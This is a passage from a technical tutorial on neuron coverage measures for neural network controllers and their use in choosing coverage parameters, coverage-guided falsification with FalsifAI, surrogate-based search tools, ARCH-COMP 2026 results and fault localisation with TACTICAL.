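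Top-$k$ neuron coverage also loses track of which neurons appear together. Ma and colleagues proposed a companion measure that records the top $k$ neurons of every layer for each input as one pattern and counts the distinct patterns. The worked trace contains three of six possible patterns: A with C, A with B, and B with C. The shuffled trace contains the same three, so the measure captures combinations but not their order. The count also can't usefully be expressed as a percentage. With four layers of ten neurons and $k = 3$, there are 120 possible sets per layer and more than 207 million patterns, and nobody knows how many of them the closed loop can produce. Guo and colleagues note that such measures report a plain count because they lack a well-defined upper limit.

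The measures also ignore how much a neuron's output affects the rest of the network. The control action is a weighted sum of the outputs in the last hidden layer. Suppose the worked trace comes from that layer, and that A has a weight of 0.5 and D a weight of 10. A contributes 0.45 to the action at its peak. D contributes 2 when its output is 0.2, and a fall to 0.1 changes the action by 1. D may well be the most influential neuron in the layer, but it is the only one that none of the eight measures covers.

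## Setting the threshold, k and the duration

In the worked trace, a threshold of 0.5 gave 75% instant neuron coverage. For the same six control steps, a threshold of 0.05 would have given 100% and 0.95 would have given 0%. A tester can get almost any percentage by changing the parameters, so it is best to fix them before computing coverage for the test suite being assessed. Lyu and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for each parameter and compare three values of each.

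### The threshold

The tester first executes a set of reference runs, records every neuron output, and finds the lowest value $\phi_{min}$ and the highest value $\phi_{max}$. The threshold lies at some fraction $q$ of the way between them:

$$h = \phi_{min} + q\,(\phi_{max} - \phi_{min})$$

Lyu and colleagues tried $q$ = 0, 5% and 10%. They went no higher because only a few neurons produce large outputs, and a strict threshold would leave out nearly all the others.

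The meaning of these fractions depends on the activation function. In a ReLU network, the lowest output is almost always 0, so $q$ = 0 counts a neuron as active whenever its output is positive. In a tanh network whose outputs run from −1 to 1, $q$ = 10% gives a threshold of −0.8. Nearly every neuron will exceed that at some step, so the measure is almost uninformative. For such a network, it makes more sense to apply the threshold to the absolute value of the output, but this changes the definition, and the tester has to say so.

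With a low threshold, weak activity counts as coverage, while a high one limits coverage to neurons whose outputs happen to be large. Using one range for the whole network makes the second problem worse. Suppose the outputs in the first layer never exceed 2 and those in the last layer reach 40. With $q$ = 10%, the threshold is 4, and no test can cover any neuron in the first layer. Using a separate range for each layer avoids this.

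The reference runs should also stay fixed once the tester has chosen them. If the tester recomputes the range after every new run, adding a run can lower coverage. For example, with outputs from 0 to 10 and $q$ = 10%, a neuron that peaks at 1.5 is covered because it exceeds the threshold of 1. If a new run drives another neuron to 20, the threshold becomes 2 and the first neuron no longer counts as covered.

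This happens because the range depends on a single extreme value. *K-SNAC* (Woo, Shin and colleagues, 2025) examined an older measure with a more severe form of the problem. That measure counts a neuron as covered only if a test pushes it above its maximum on the training data. If training and test data come from the same distribution, the chance of this for any one neuron is roughly the size of the test set divided by the combined size of both sets. In the paper's experiments on image classifiers, the measure mostly reflected the number of test images, with which it had a correlation of 0.97.

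Woo and colleagues replace the maximum with the neuron's mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation. For a normal distribution, a multiple of 1.645 separates the top 5% of values and 2.326 the top 1%. With these multiples, the correlation with test-set size fell to 0.14 and 0.20, respectively. They caution that neuron values are only approximately normal, that no theory determines which multiple to use, and that they have not shown that the new measure finds more faults. Their measure also uses the sum before the activation function, whereas the eight measures here use the output after it. The outputs of a ReLU neuron that is 0 most of the time are far from normally distributed, so for controllers a percentile of the recorded outputs is probably the simpler choice.

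The differential measures need a threshold for changes, but a threshold taken from the range of outputs can be badly wrong. At $q$ = 0 in the tanh network, the "required rise" would be −1, which a falling neuron can satisfy. The tester should instead record each neuron's largest rise and fall within a window and set the required change inside that range.

### k and the size of the layer

Lyu and colleagues chose $k$ by the width of the layers:

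| Neurons per layer | Values of k | Instant coverage after one control step |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1, 2, 3 | 20%, 40%, 60% |
| 10 | 2, 3, 4 | 20%, 30%, 40% |
| 15 | 3, 4, 5 | 20%, 27%, 33% |

The smallest value of $k$ is a fifth of the layer's neurons in every case, which is a reasonable starting point. The larger values are less comparable across networks, since $k$ = 3 is more than half of a five-neuron layer.

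If $k$ is too high, most neurons qualify most of the time and the measure no longer distinguishes between them. When $k$ equals the layer width, coverage is 100% for any test. If $k$ is too low, one or two neurons with large outputs can stay in the top $k$ throughout, and the measure misses changes among the rest. Lyu and colleagues also suggest a higher $k$ where the outputs are more widely spread.

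A very small $k$ causes another problem for timed top-k coverage. Suppose two neurons have nearly equal outputs, well above the others, and keep alternating as the highest. With $k$ = 1, every swap resets both counters, whereas with $k$ = 2, both neurons stay in the top two and count as continuously active.

### The duration and the speed of the plant

The duration $\Delta$ should match the time the plant takes to respond to the controller. Lyu and colleagues used 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds for all their systems, reasoning that each system's behaviour changes within about a second. In the earlier braking example, nine missed control steps, or 0.9 seconds without braking, were enough to turn a safe run into a failure. A 5-second window would miss a neuron that was active for exactly 0.9 seconds.

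The recovery times in the requirements, 5 seconds for the cruise control and 1.5 seconds for the fuel controller, give a rough idea of the relevant time scale. For the water tank, *Benchmarks*, a web page that describes the same four plants, requires the level to be close to its target only from second 4 to 5, 9 to 10 and 14 to 15, which leaves about four seconds to settle before each check. A window of 1.5 seconds is as long as the fuel controller's recovery time but less than a third of the cruise control's, so using one set of durations for all the plants is mainly for convenience. A tester with access to the simulator can get a better estimate for each plant by changing the control action abruptly and timing how long the output takes to change noticeably.

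As $\Delta$ approaches zero, timed coverage becomes the same as instant coverage. A longer window makes the timed and monotonic measures stricter but the differential ones more lenient, so a tester may want a different duration for each kind.

### What the comparison found

Lyu and colleagues compared 48 combinations of measure and settings on 716 controllers into which they had inserted faults. These settings came out best:

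| Measure | Threshold | k | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant neuron | 0% | – | – |
| Instant top-k | – | small | – |
| Timed neuron | 0% | – | 0.5 s |
| Timed top-k | – | medium | 1 s |
| Positive differential | 0% | – | 1.5 s |
| Negative differential | 0% | – | 0.5 s |
| Monotonic increase | – | – | 0.5 s |
| Monotonic decrease | – | – | 0.5 s |

The clearest result is that a threshold of 0% beat 5% and 10% at every duration, in all four measures that use a threshold. For timed top-k, the choice of $k$ mattered more than the duration. The three best settings all used the medium $k$, and 1 second was only slightly better than 0.5 seconds. Instant top-k shows no steady trend, as the small $k$ did best, followed by the large and then the medium.

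Lyu and colleagues suspect that long windows make the conditions so strict that neurons seldom meet them. That would explain the results for the timed and monotonic measures, but not why the negative differential measure, which gets more lenient with a longer window, also did best at 0.5 seconds. The duration should hardly matter to either differential measure in a ReLU network at the 0% setting, where the required change is 0. An output that rises at all within a window must rise between two neighbouring steps, so even the shortest window includes such a rise. The 1.5 seconds in the table therefore deserves little weight.

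Lyu and colleagues tuned these settings for locating faulty neurons, which is a different task from judging a test suite. Locating faults means comparing how often each neuron is active in passing and in failing runs, so a neuron that is active in 40 of 50 failing runs and 10 of 50 passing runs is informative. In suite coverage, that neuron is covered after the first run in which it is active, and the other 49 add nothing. A low threshold can therefore work well for locating faults and still bring a suite's coverage close to 100% almost immediately.

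To judge a suite, a tester can compute coverage on the reference runs at several settings and look for one where coverage still has room to increase. Suites should also rank in the same order at that setting as at neighbouring ones. If suite A has higher coverage than suite B at a threshold of 5% but lower coverage at 10%, the comparison reflects the threshold more than the tests.

### Windows, samples and coarse logs

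A window that spans $m$ sampling periods holds $m + 1$ samples, so the three durations in the comparison correspond to 6, 11 and 16 samples at a sampling period of 0.1 seconds. Forgetting the extra sample shortens a 1-second window only slightly, to 0.9 seconds. At the worked trace's sampling period of 0.5 seconds, the same mistake halves the window, and neuron C would wrongly count for timed top-2 coverage.

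Rounding can cause the same error. In double-precision arithmetic, 0.3 divided by 0.1 is slightly less than 3, so a program that rounds down counts two 0.1-second sampling periods in a 0.3-second window. Setting the duration as a whole number of periods avoids the division.

A log that keeps only some of the control steps causes a larger error. Suppose a controller runs every 0.1 seconds, and one neuron is in the top 3 of its layer from second 2.0 to second 3.0, except for a brief drop-out at 2.3:

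| Time (s) | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the top 3 | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| In a log every 0.5 s | yes | | | | | yes | | | | | yes |

The longest unbroken stretch has seven samples and spans 0.6 seconds, so with $\Delta$ = 1 second the neuron is not covered. The coarse log has three entries in a row, exactly the number a 1-second window requires at that spacing, so there the neuron counts as covered.

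Coarse logs inflate the monotonic measures in the same way, by omitting small reversals. They tend to lower instant and differential coverage, because a brief spike can fall between two entries. They occasionally lower timed coverage too. For example, a neuron active from second 2.1 to 3.1 satisfies the full window, but a coarse log records it as active only at 2.5 and 3.0.

### Signs of a bad setting

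When coverage saturates, a plot of coverage against the number of runs rises steeply and then stays flat. Usman and colleagues saw this on the digit recogniser LeNet-5, where a tenth of the test images brought neuron coverage and top-k coverage to their maximum. In another experiment, neuron coverage with a threshold of 0 was 100% even for a set of images that all showed the same digit. A stricter setting may help. Counting how many runs cover each neuron, as their tool does for test inputs, may also help, because that count can keep changing after the percentage has stopped.

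A curve can also flatten below 100% because some neurons are impossible to cover. Suppose a ReLU neuron in the first layer has two inputs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, weights of 0.3 and −0.5, and a bias of −0.4. Its sum is at most −0.1, which it reaches when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. The neuron therefore always outputs 0 and can never satisfy the two threshold measures (with a threshold of 0 or more), the two differential ones or the two monotonic ones. The same calculation works for later layers, but the bounds become looser, so a positive upper bound does not prove that a neuron can become active.

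Usman and colleagues found a neuron that no test covered and suggested that either the neuron is unnecessary or the tests have not exercised it. On TinyTaxiNet, a small network that estimates an aircraft's position from runway images, about a third of the neurons never exceeded 0 on any of 7,386 test images. For a controller, a tester can narrow down the cause by feeding the network many random inputs without the plant. If one of them activates the neuron, the tester still has to find out whether the closed loop ever reaches such an input. If none does, the neuron may be permanently inactive, and the calculation above may prove that it is.

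A tester may leave cases proven impossible to cover out of the total, provided the report lists them. Leaving out every neuron that no run has covered would make coverage 100% regardless of what the runs tested.

Ties at zero are harder to spot, because the coverage percentages look normal. If the software breaks ties by the neurons' position in the list, even timed top-k coverage can count a neuron as covered when its output is 0 for the whole run. Shuffling the neurons within each layer and recomputing coverage exposes the problem, since the shuffle should not change which neurons are covered. Another useful check is to count the control steps at which fewer than $k$ neurons in a layer have a positive output.

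Comparisons between networks of different widths go wrong because instant top-k coverage starts at a different value in each. If all layers have $n$ neurons, a tester can subtract the guaranteed part:

$$\text{adjusted coverage} = \frac{\text{coverage} - k/n}{1 - k/n}$$

With $k$ = 3, a controller with five neurons per layer and 80% coverage has an adjusted figure of 50%, as does one with fifteen neurons per layer and 60% coverage. The first controller's raw coverage is 20 points higher, but both suites have covered half of the neurons left uncovered after the first step. The adjustment does not remove the difference in resolution. Each neuron accounts for 6.7 percentage points of coverage in a network of 15 neurons and 1.7 in a network of 60.

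### What to report with a coverage figure

Measures with the same name can have different definitions. Usman and colleagues report top-k coverage of 88.57% for LeNet-1 with $k$ set to 10 and 1.0% with $k$ set to 1,000. Under the definition used here, raising $k$ can never lower coverage, so their tool must compute a different measure.

Software libraries make further choices that a user may not notice. *Source code for mindarmour.fuzz_testing.model_coverage_metrics*, from the machine-learning framework MindSpore, requires an output to be strictly greater than the threshold. It first averages outputs over every dimension of the data beyond the first two, which suits images because it reduces a grid of outputs to one number. If the data were arranged by run, neuron and control step, the same code would average over time and erase short activations. In dnn-tip, another coverage library, the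 unit of coverage can be a neuron or a range of one neuron's outputs, depending on the measure, so two percentages from the library may have different denominators.

Guo and colleagues list standardised evaluation and tool support among the field's open needs. Until there is a standard, a tester has to write the details out. An entry for an invented cruise controller might look like this:

| Item | Example |
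|---|---|
| Controller | Version 12, four hidden layers of ten ReLU neurons, all counted |
| Measure | Timed top-k, with the formula |
| k and tie rule | k = 3, and the output must also be positive |
| Threshold | None for this measure (otherwise its value, the reference runs behind it, and whether the comparison is strict) |
| Duration | 1 s, or 11 samples |
| Sampling | Controller and log both every 0.1 s, with a note on any late or missing steps |
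| Test suite | 100 runs of 50 s, with the input ranges, the selection method and the random seed |
| Processing | Windows kept within single runs, no columns removed |
| Result | 22 of 40 neurons (55%), no neurons excluded |
| Other settings | Results for k = 2 and 4 and for 0.5 s and 1.5 s |

The public code for *FalsifAI* is a useful model for the rest. It includes the controllers, a configuration file for each plant, and the scripts that generate the tests. A supplier can also provide the neuron outputs, about 16 megabytes for the 100 runs in this example, so that an assessor can try other settings.

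## Using coverage to steer the search for failures

A search program can compute coverage after every run and use it to choose the next run. *FalsifAI* does this by adding coverage to falsification, the search for an input signal that makes the system violate its requirement.

### Ordinary falsification, step by step

An optimiser, an algorithm that looks for the lowest value of a function, needs a short list of numbers to vary, so the tester has to describe the input signal with a few numbers. In a 50-second run of the cruise control, the lead car might hold one acceleration for each five-second segment, so ten numbers determine the whole signal. The simulator executes the run, a monitor computes its robustness, and the optimiser uses the result to propose the next ten numbers. The search ends when a run has negative robustness or the tester reaches the allowed number of simulations.

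This description limits what the search can find. Five-second segments can't represent a lead car that brakes for only two seconds. Two-second segments could, but then the optimiser would have 25 numbers to vary instead of ten.

The way input signals are described can greatly affect how often random inputs find a failure. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a yearly competition between falsification tools. After an automatic transmission shifts into first gear, it must stay there for at least 2.5 seconds. Random inputs violated this requirement in 1 of 10 attempts under one description of the throttle and brake signals. When the description instead kept both signals constant for at least five seconds at a time, random inputs violated it in all 10 attempts, after about 20 simulations on average.

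A common optimiser is simulated annealing, which Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems*, set out as follows:

1. Pick a random input signal, simulate it and compute its robustness.
2. Change the signal slightly and simulate again. If the robustness is negative, stop and report the signal.
3. If the new robustness is lower than the old one, continue from the new signal.
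4. If it is higher by an amount $a$, continue from the new signal anyway with probability $e^{-a/T}$, and otherwise keep the old one. The "temperature" $T$ falls as the search goes on, so such uphill moves become rarer.
5. After a set number of changes, start again from another random signal.

### How the search gets stuck

Suppose the lead car brakes hard once during the run, and the search varies only the time at which it starts. The (invented) robustness values are:

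| Start of braking (s) | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness (m) | +6 | +3 | +1 | +4 | +7 | +5 | −2 |

A search that starts at second 10, moves five seconds at a time and accepts only steps that lower robustness will stop at second 15. Robustness is higher on both sides of second 15, so it is a local minimum, and the search never reaches the failure at second 35.

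Simulated annealing can escape the local minimum by accepting a rise of 3 metres to reach second 20 and another 3 metres to reach second 25. At a temperature of 3, it accepts each rise with a probability of 37%, and both with a probability of about 14%. At a temperature of 1, the probability of accepting both is 0.25%. Restarting from another random signal also helps, and in this example a restart at second 30 or 35 would find the failure quickly. With ten numbers to vary instead of one, a random restart is much less likely to land near a small failing region.

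Robustness can also be a poor guide when a requirement combines quantities in different units. Suppose a car must stay below 120 km/h and its engine below 4,750 revolutions per minute. At 60 km/h and 4,650 revolutions per minute, the margins are 60 and 100. The robustness of the combined requirement is the smaller margin, 60, so it depends only on the car's speed, even though the engine is within about 2% of its limit. A small change in engine speed doesn't alter the robustness, so the optimiser gets no signal that it is approaching a violation.

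In *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021), Song, Lyu and colleagues tested how much such problems matter for neural controllers. They applied four search algorithms to nine systems, two from the falsification toolbox Breach and two from another toolbox, S-TaLiRo. Each algorithm had 30 trials per controller, with up to 300 simulations per trial. According to the companion web page, *RQ2*, none of the algorithms made any of the three neural controllers for a chemical reactor fail. On one neural fuel controller, one Breach algorithm found a failure in all 30 trials and the other in 10, while the S-TaLiRo algorithms found none. On one cruise controller, two of the algorithms found a single failure each, which may have taken close to 9,000 simulations.

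*RQ2* attributes the unsuccessful searches partly to the choice of algorithm and partly to local minima, which it considers more common in systems with neural controllers. But a search also finds no failures when the controller is safe, and 30 unsuccessful trials aren't enough to tell whether a controller is safe or has failures that are hard to reach.

### FalsifAI's two loops

The usual remedy for local minima is to make the search explore more widely. *Classification and Coverage-Based Falsification* (2017) did this by directing the search towards parts of the input space that it had not yet sampled. It avoided using coverage of the plant's states because industrial models often don't expose them and a search can waste a lot of time trying to reach unreachable states.

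However, different inputs don't always produce different behaviour. If the lead car is 200 metres ahead, the cruise controller holds its set speed whether the lead car speeds up or slows down slightly. Both signals add to input coverage, but the network does the same thing in both runs. Neuron coverage would show that the second run added nothing.

Lyu describes the framework as an outer loop that explores and an inner loop that exploits what the outer loop has found. Guo and colleagues add that the outer loop keeps its signals in a first-in, first-out queue. The search goes roughly like this:

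1. Simulate some input signals and put those that raise coverage in a queue.
2. Take the signal at the front of the queue and search its neighbourhood for signals with lower robustness, as in ordinary falsification.
3. If a run has negative robustness, stop and report its input signal.
4. If a run doesn't violate the requirement but raises coverage, add its signal to the queue.
5. Go on to the next signal in the queue.

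The search uses coverage to choose which signals to start from and robustness to choose how to change them. In the braking example, the signal that brakes at second 30 has a robustness of +5, so a search guided only by robustness would prefer the one that brakes at second 15, with +1. But suppose that braking at second 30 keeps a neuron in the top three of its layer for a full second, which no earlier run did. Timed top-3 coverage then rises from, say, 22 to 23 of the 40 neurons, and the search adds the signal to its queue. When the inner search reaches that signal, it tries braking at second 35 and finds the failure.

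Coverage could just as easily have risen at second 5. The inner search would then have moved on to second 10 and then second 15, and got stuck in the same local minimum as before. The method works only if unfamiliar neuron behaviour occurs near failures more often than it would by chance.

The rule for joining the queue also limits how long coverage can help. A signal raises coverage only if it covers at least one new neuron, so with a 40-neuron controller, at most 40 signals can join the queue for raising coverage. For instant top-3 coverage with ten neurons per layer, the first run already covers at least 12 neurons, so at most 28 more signals can join this way. If coverage reaches 100% after five runs, as it may with a threshold of 0%, it can't guide the search any further. Neurons that no input can cover do less harm, because covering any new neuron counts as progress and the search doesn't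 depend on covering a particular one.

### What the evaluation found

The evaluation of *FalsifAI* used three systems: the adaptive cruise control, the engine fuel controller and a power converter that changes one direct-current voltage into another. In total, it tested 18 neural controllers against six requirements in more than 12,000 experiment runs. It compared *FalsifAI* with Breach, S-TaLiRo and a search guided by coverage of the input space.

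Lyu reports how often each approach succeeded in 30 trials on six of the cruise controllers. The full framework did significantly better than Breach and S-TaLiRo. Its results were close to or better than those of the search guided by input coverage, and the project's poster for *FalsifAI* states that the framework was not always better.

Comparing FalsifAI with the search guided by input coverage is a better test of the neuron measures than comparing it with Breach and S-TaLiRo. FalsifAI differs from those two tools both in spreading its search over many starting points and in using neuron outputs to choose them. The search guided by input coverage also spreads out, but it doesn't use neuron outputs. Since it came close to FalsifAI on some controllers, a good part of FalsifAI's advantage over Breach and S-TaLiRo probably comes from broader exploration.

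The poster also has a row of benchmark counts for each kind of guidance:

| Guidance | Number of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Input coverage | 1 |
| Instant neuron | 3 |
| Instant top-k | 3 |
| Timed neuron | 4 |
| Timed top-k | 5 |
| Positive differential | 4 |
| Negative differential | 2 |
| Monotonic increase | 2 |
| Monotonic decrease | 2 |

The poster concludes from this that all eight neuron measures guide the search better than input coverage does, so a higher count must be better. It doesn't define when a benchmark counts for a measure. Each number is probably how many benchmarks that guidance performed best on, but it could also be how many it handled significantly better than some baseline. The counts add up to 26, which is more than the number of controllers, so a benchmark is probably a controller paired with a requirement, unless several measures could tie for best.

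Even if the counts are wins, they are too small to rank the measures. If 26 wins were distributed at random among the nine kinds of guidance, input coverage would finish alone in last place at most one time in nine, so its low count is only weak evidence that looking at neurons helps. The lead of timed top-k coverage is even weaker evidence of an advantage, because at least one of the nine kinds would get five or more wins by chance more than three-quarters of the time.

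The poster reports that the framework works well for controllers of different sizes, but it doesn't give a figure for the extra time. Computing the measures should take little time for small controllers, since a computer can rank ten neurons in each of four layers at 500 control steps in far less than a second. The simulations used for exploring probably add more time. If a search is limited to 300 simulations and uses 100 of them to look for signals that raise coverage, only 200 remain for lowering robustness. A fair comparison has to count both sets of simulations.

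### Searching on a simpler stand-in

Much recent work on falsification has tried to speed up each search step by replacing the slow part of the system with a simpler model. Shi and colleagues timed the search tool PSY-TaLiRo, the Python version of S-TaLiRo, on a simulated car that steers itself along a road. Executing the neural network took 78.8% of total time, and executing the plant took only 14.2%.

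Their tool, Synthify, replaces the network with a proxy, a short program that imitates it. For the self-driving car, the proxy is a single line that computes the steering signal $\delta$ from the heading angle $\eta$ and the distance $d$ from the centre of the road:

$$\delta = 0.207\,\eta - 0.313\,d - 0.272$$

Synthify starts with random coefficients and adjusts them until the proxy's outputs resemble the network's. It then runs simulated annealing on the system with the proxy in place. When this search finds a violation, Synthify repeats the run with the real network. If the violation disappears, it adjusts the proxy and continues.

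Synthify also splits a requirement joined by "and" into its parts. The self-driving car must keep its heading within 90 degrees either way and stay within 2 metres of the centre line on either side, which makes four parts. In 50 trials, PSY-TaLiRo kept violating the heading limits but never violated the distance limits. Nine times out of ten, Synthify picks a random part to attack. Otherwise, it picks the part with the lowest robustness so far.

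Across eight systems, Synthify found a violation in 100% of trials, compared with 54.5% for PSY-TaLiRo. Shi and colleagues describe this as an 83.5% higher success rate, a relative increase. PSY-TaLiRo succeeded in at least 96% of trials on four of the systems, but in only 42% on a platoon of four cars and in none on the other three. On the five systems where both tools found violations, Synthify took 2.6 seconds on average to find one, compared with 33.2 seconds for PSY-TaLiRo.

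They then removed parts of Synthify to see which of them mattered:

| Version | Trials that found a violation | Time for 50 trials | Parts of the requirement violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Synthify | 100% | 97.0 s | 83.9% |
| Without adjusting the proxy after false alarms | 87.5% | 94.5 s | 71.4% |
| Without any proxy | 51.7% | 781.3 s | 53.1% |
| Without choosing among the parts | 100% | 78.1 s | 46.0% |

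The proxy accounts for the speed and much of the success rate, while choosing among the parts makes the failures more varied.

These results weaken the case for neuron coverage. Synthify does most of its searching on a formula that has no neurons and whose outputs differed from the network's by an average of 19% of the output range. The formula still led to real violations in every trial. On these systems, a rough approximation of the control law was enough to find failures without details of neuron behaviour.

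The systems may have been easy in this respect, though, because Shi and colleagues started from 15 and left out seven whose controllers had never violated their requirements in earlier experiments. A linear proxy is also least useful where the network behaves in ways that no simple formula would, and neuron coverage should help to find such behaviour. Shi and colleagues did not compare Synthify with FalsifAI, which needs access to the inside of the system. Synthify's search needs only inputs and outputs.

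FlexiFal, presented in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Kundu, Gon and Ray, 2025), goes further and replaces the whole system, including the plant, with a learned model. One version trains a neural network to imitate the system, but handles only requirements about reaching certain states. The other uses a decision tree and handles STL requirements in general. It simulates the system on a batch of input signals and fits a tree that predicts robustness from the input values. Each leaf of the tree corresponds to ranges for some of the inputs, such as "acceleration below −2 in the third segment and above 1 in the fourth". FlexiFal picks a leaf with negative predicted robustness, or the one closest to zero if there is none, and simulates signals within its ranges. If none fails, it adds more data and fits the tree again. A tester can read these ranges directly, an advantage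 over an optimiser that returns only one failing signal.

In *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments*, Elimelech, Lahijanian and Kavraki (2024) treated the search for a failing run as a planning problem, like a robot's search for a path to a goal. In their experiments on an obstacle-avoiding car with a neural controller, their planner outperformed the alternatives they tried.

### The 2026 falsification competition

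ARCH-COMP offers the broadest current comparison of falsification tools. In 2026, eight took part. Each had ten trials per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per trial, and an independent checker tested many of the failing signals they reported. None of the descriptions that Khandait and colleagues give of the tools mentions neuron outputs or neuron coverage:

| Tool | What guides its search |
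|---|---|
| ARIsTEO | A fast model fitted to the system's inputs and outputs |
| ATheNA | Robustness combined with a score that an engineer writes by hand |
| CRLFal | A learning agent, rewarded at each step for moving towards a violation |
| FalCAuN | A finite-state model learned from the system |
| FlexiFal | The decision tree |
| ForeSee | Robustness of selected parts of the requirement, to avoid the problem with units |
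| GLLMPro | A large language model that proposes inputs |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | A statistical model of how robustness depends on the inputs |

Ψ-TaLiRo is PSY-TaLiRo under another spelling. Lyu, Zhang and Arcaini, three of the six researchers behind FalsifAI, entered ForeSee.

The absence of neuron coverage from the competition is only weak evidence against it, because only two of the competition's systems have neural controllers. One of them is a steam condenser controlled by a recurrent network, which has its own memory. No tool tested on the condenser found a violation of its requirement.

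The other is a controller that holds a magnet at a chosen height. Whenever the chosen height changes, the magnet must settle close to it within a short time. The competition includes a standard version of this requirement and another with a wider tolerance, which is harder to violate. For the input format that most tools used, the results were:

| Search | Standard tolerance: failures found in 10 trials | Wider tolerance: failures found in 10 trials |
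|---|---|---|
| Random inputs | 10 | 4 |
| ARIsTEO | 10 | 1 |
| ForeSee | 10 | 5 |
| GLLMPro | 10 | 10 |
| Ψ-TaLiRo | 10 | 0 |

With the standard tolerance, random inputs always found a failure, but they took 277 simulations on average, compared with 76 for Ψ-TaLiRo. With the wider tolerance, random inputs did better than two of the four tools. Comparing a new search only with other optimisers can therefore make it look better than it is, so every such comparison should include random inputs.

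GLLMPro's results are the most surprising in the competition. It gives a language model the requirement, the names and ranges of the input signals, and the robustness of earlier runs, then prompts it for new inputs to try. The model was a version of GPT-5 from August 2025, on a low reasoning setting, so newer models could probably do better. For the requirement that a car stay below a speed of 120 for 20 seconds, GLLMPro found a violation with its first simulation in all ten trials, while random inputs never found one. A person who knows what a throttle does would also start by pressing it all the way down, but an optimiser given only numbers has to find this by trial and error. On a requirement about the distances between five cars, GLLMPro found a violation in only 7 of 10 trials, while random inputs found one in all ten.

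FlexiFal's results were just as uneven. It violated one fuel-control requirement in all ten trials, while random inputs never violated it. But on the same requirement about five cars, FlexiFal needed 450 simulations and random search needed 37. Khandait and colleagues declined to name a winner and noted that some tools need time-consuming tuning for each problem.

### Testing the guidance on a particular controller

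Nobody has published a direct comparison between FalsifAI and these newer tools, so a tester considering coverage guidance has to try it. A useful experiment gives the same simulation budget to random inputs, a search guided by robustness alone, and two versions of a two-loop search, one that chooses its starting signals by input coverage and one that chooses them by neuron coverage. If only the neuron coverage version does well, the neuron outputs are probably helping. If both two-loop versions do equally well, input coverage is the simpler choice because it doesn't require access to the network.

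Small differences in such an experiment can easily arise by chance. If one search succeeds in 20 of 30 trials and another in 15, a gap of that size would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two were equally good. Recording which part of the requirement each failure violates and what the lead car was doing also helps, because an engineer may learn less from ten failures of the same kind than from three different ones.

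The public code for *FalsifAI* is a practical starting point. It uses Breach to compute robustness, and its configuration files let the tester set the model, the input ranges and the optimiser. Because each of the eight measures has its own file, a tester can add input coverage as a ninth without changing the rest of the search.

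## Tracing a failure back to neurons

A failing run shows that the controller went wrong, but not which of its weights to change. For ordinary programs, fault localisation tools narrow the search by comparing the statements that passing and failing tests execute. *DeepFault* (2019) applied this idea to neural networks that classify single inputs, counting how often each neuron was active when the network was right and when it was wrong. In 2025 Lyu and colleagues adapted it for controllers in a tool called TACTICAL, which uses the eight coverage conditions to decide whether a neuron was active in a run.

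### From failing runs to a ranked list

TACTICAL needs a test suite, an STL requirement and one of the eight conditions. It then works as follows:

1. Simulate every test and record the neuron outputs.
2. Check each run against the requirement. If it fails, find the time τ at which the violation begins.
3. Check whether each neuron met the condition, over the whole run if the run passed and only up to τ if it failed.
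4. For each neuron, count the passing and failing runs in which it was active and those in which it was not.
5. Turn these four counts into a suspiciousness score, and return the neurons with the highest scores.

The cut at τ excludes controller executions that came too late to cause the failure. If the gap falls below 10 metres at second 22, nothing the controller did at second 25 can have caused it. In *AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023), a diagnosis program finds τ by working through the formula operator by operator and collecting the moments at which a failed inequality makes the whole formula fail. These moments form the violation episode, which starts at τ.

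TACTICAL's approach suits a plain "always" requirement better than one that allows time to recover. Suppose the requirement allows the gap to stay below the safe distance for five seconds, but it drops below at second 20 and stays there for eight. The episode begins at second 20, but the controller still had five seconds to restore the gap, and TACTICAL leaves out what the neurons did in that time. The repair method in *AUTOREPAIR* searches for a corrected stretch of control signal, and the correction can continue until the episode ends.

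Cutting failing runs at the violation also gives neurons less time to become active in them. If the violation occurs at second 5 of a 50-second run, only a tenth of the control steps are left to examine. A neuron that is only occasionally active will therefore look more typical of passing runs than it is. Cutting the passing runs at similar times would reduce this bias, but TACTICAL examines them in full.

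### Suspiciousness scores

The score that worked best for Lyu and colleagues is Tarantula, which comes from ordinary software testing. Let $F$ and $P$ be the numbers of failing and passing runs, and $f_n$ and $p_n$ the numbers of each in which neuron $n$ was active:

$$\text{Tarantula}(n) = \frac{f_n/F}{f_n/F + p_n/P}$$

Suppose a suite has 20 failing and 80 passing runs. A neuron active in 18 of the failing runs and 20 of the passing ones has rates of 0.9 and 0.25, so its score is 0.9/1.15, or 0.78. A neuron active in 18 failing and 72 passing runs has a rate of 0.9 in both groups and a score of 0.5, so its activity carries no information about failure. If a neuron is never active, the formula divides 0 by 0, and the software needs a rule for that case.

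Lyu and colleagues compared seven scores. Two of the others show how much the formula can matter. Jaccard divides $f_n$ by $F + p_n$, and Op2 is $f_n - p_n/(P+1)$:

| Neuron active in | Tarantula | Jaccard | Op2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 failing, 20 passing runs | 0.78 | 0.45 | 17.8 |
| 18 failing, 72 passing runs | 0.50 | 0.20 | 17.1 |
| All 20 failing, all 80 passing runs | 0.50 | 0.20 | 19.0 |
| 1 failing run, no passing runs | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.0 |

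Op2 ranks the neuron that is always active first, because passing runs can never subtract as much as a single failing run adds. This weighting makes sense for a program with one faulty statement, because every failing test has to execute that statement. It works badly for neurons, many of which are active in almost every run. In the comparison, Jaccard came second and Op2 came last. As the last row shows, Tarantula can give a neuron a perfect score based on one failing run, so a tester should look at the counts as well as the ranking.

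### An experiment with planted faults

To measure how well TACTICAL works, Lyu and colleagues planted faults in controllers so that they would know which neurons were faulty. They used two controllers for each of four plants: the cruise control, the fuel control, the water tank and a steam condenser, whose pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. They paired controllers with requirements to get 12 correct benchmarks, each of which passed all 100 of its tests.

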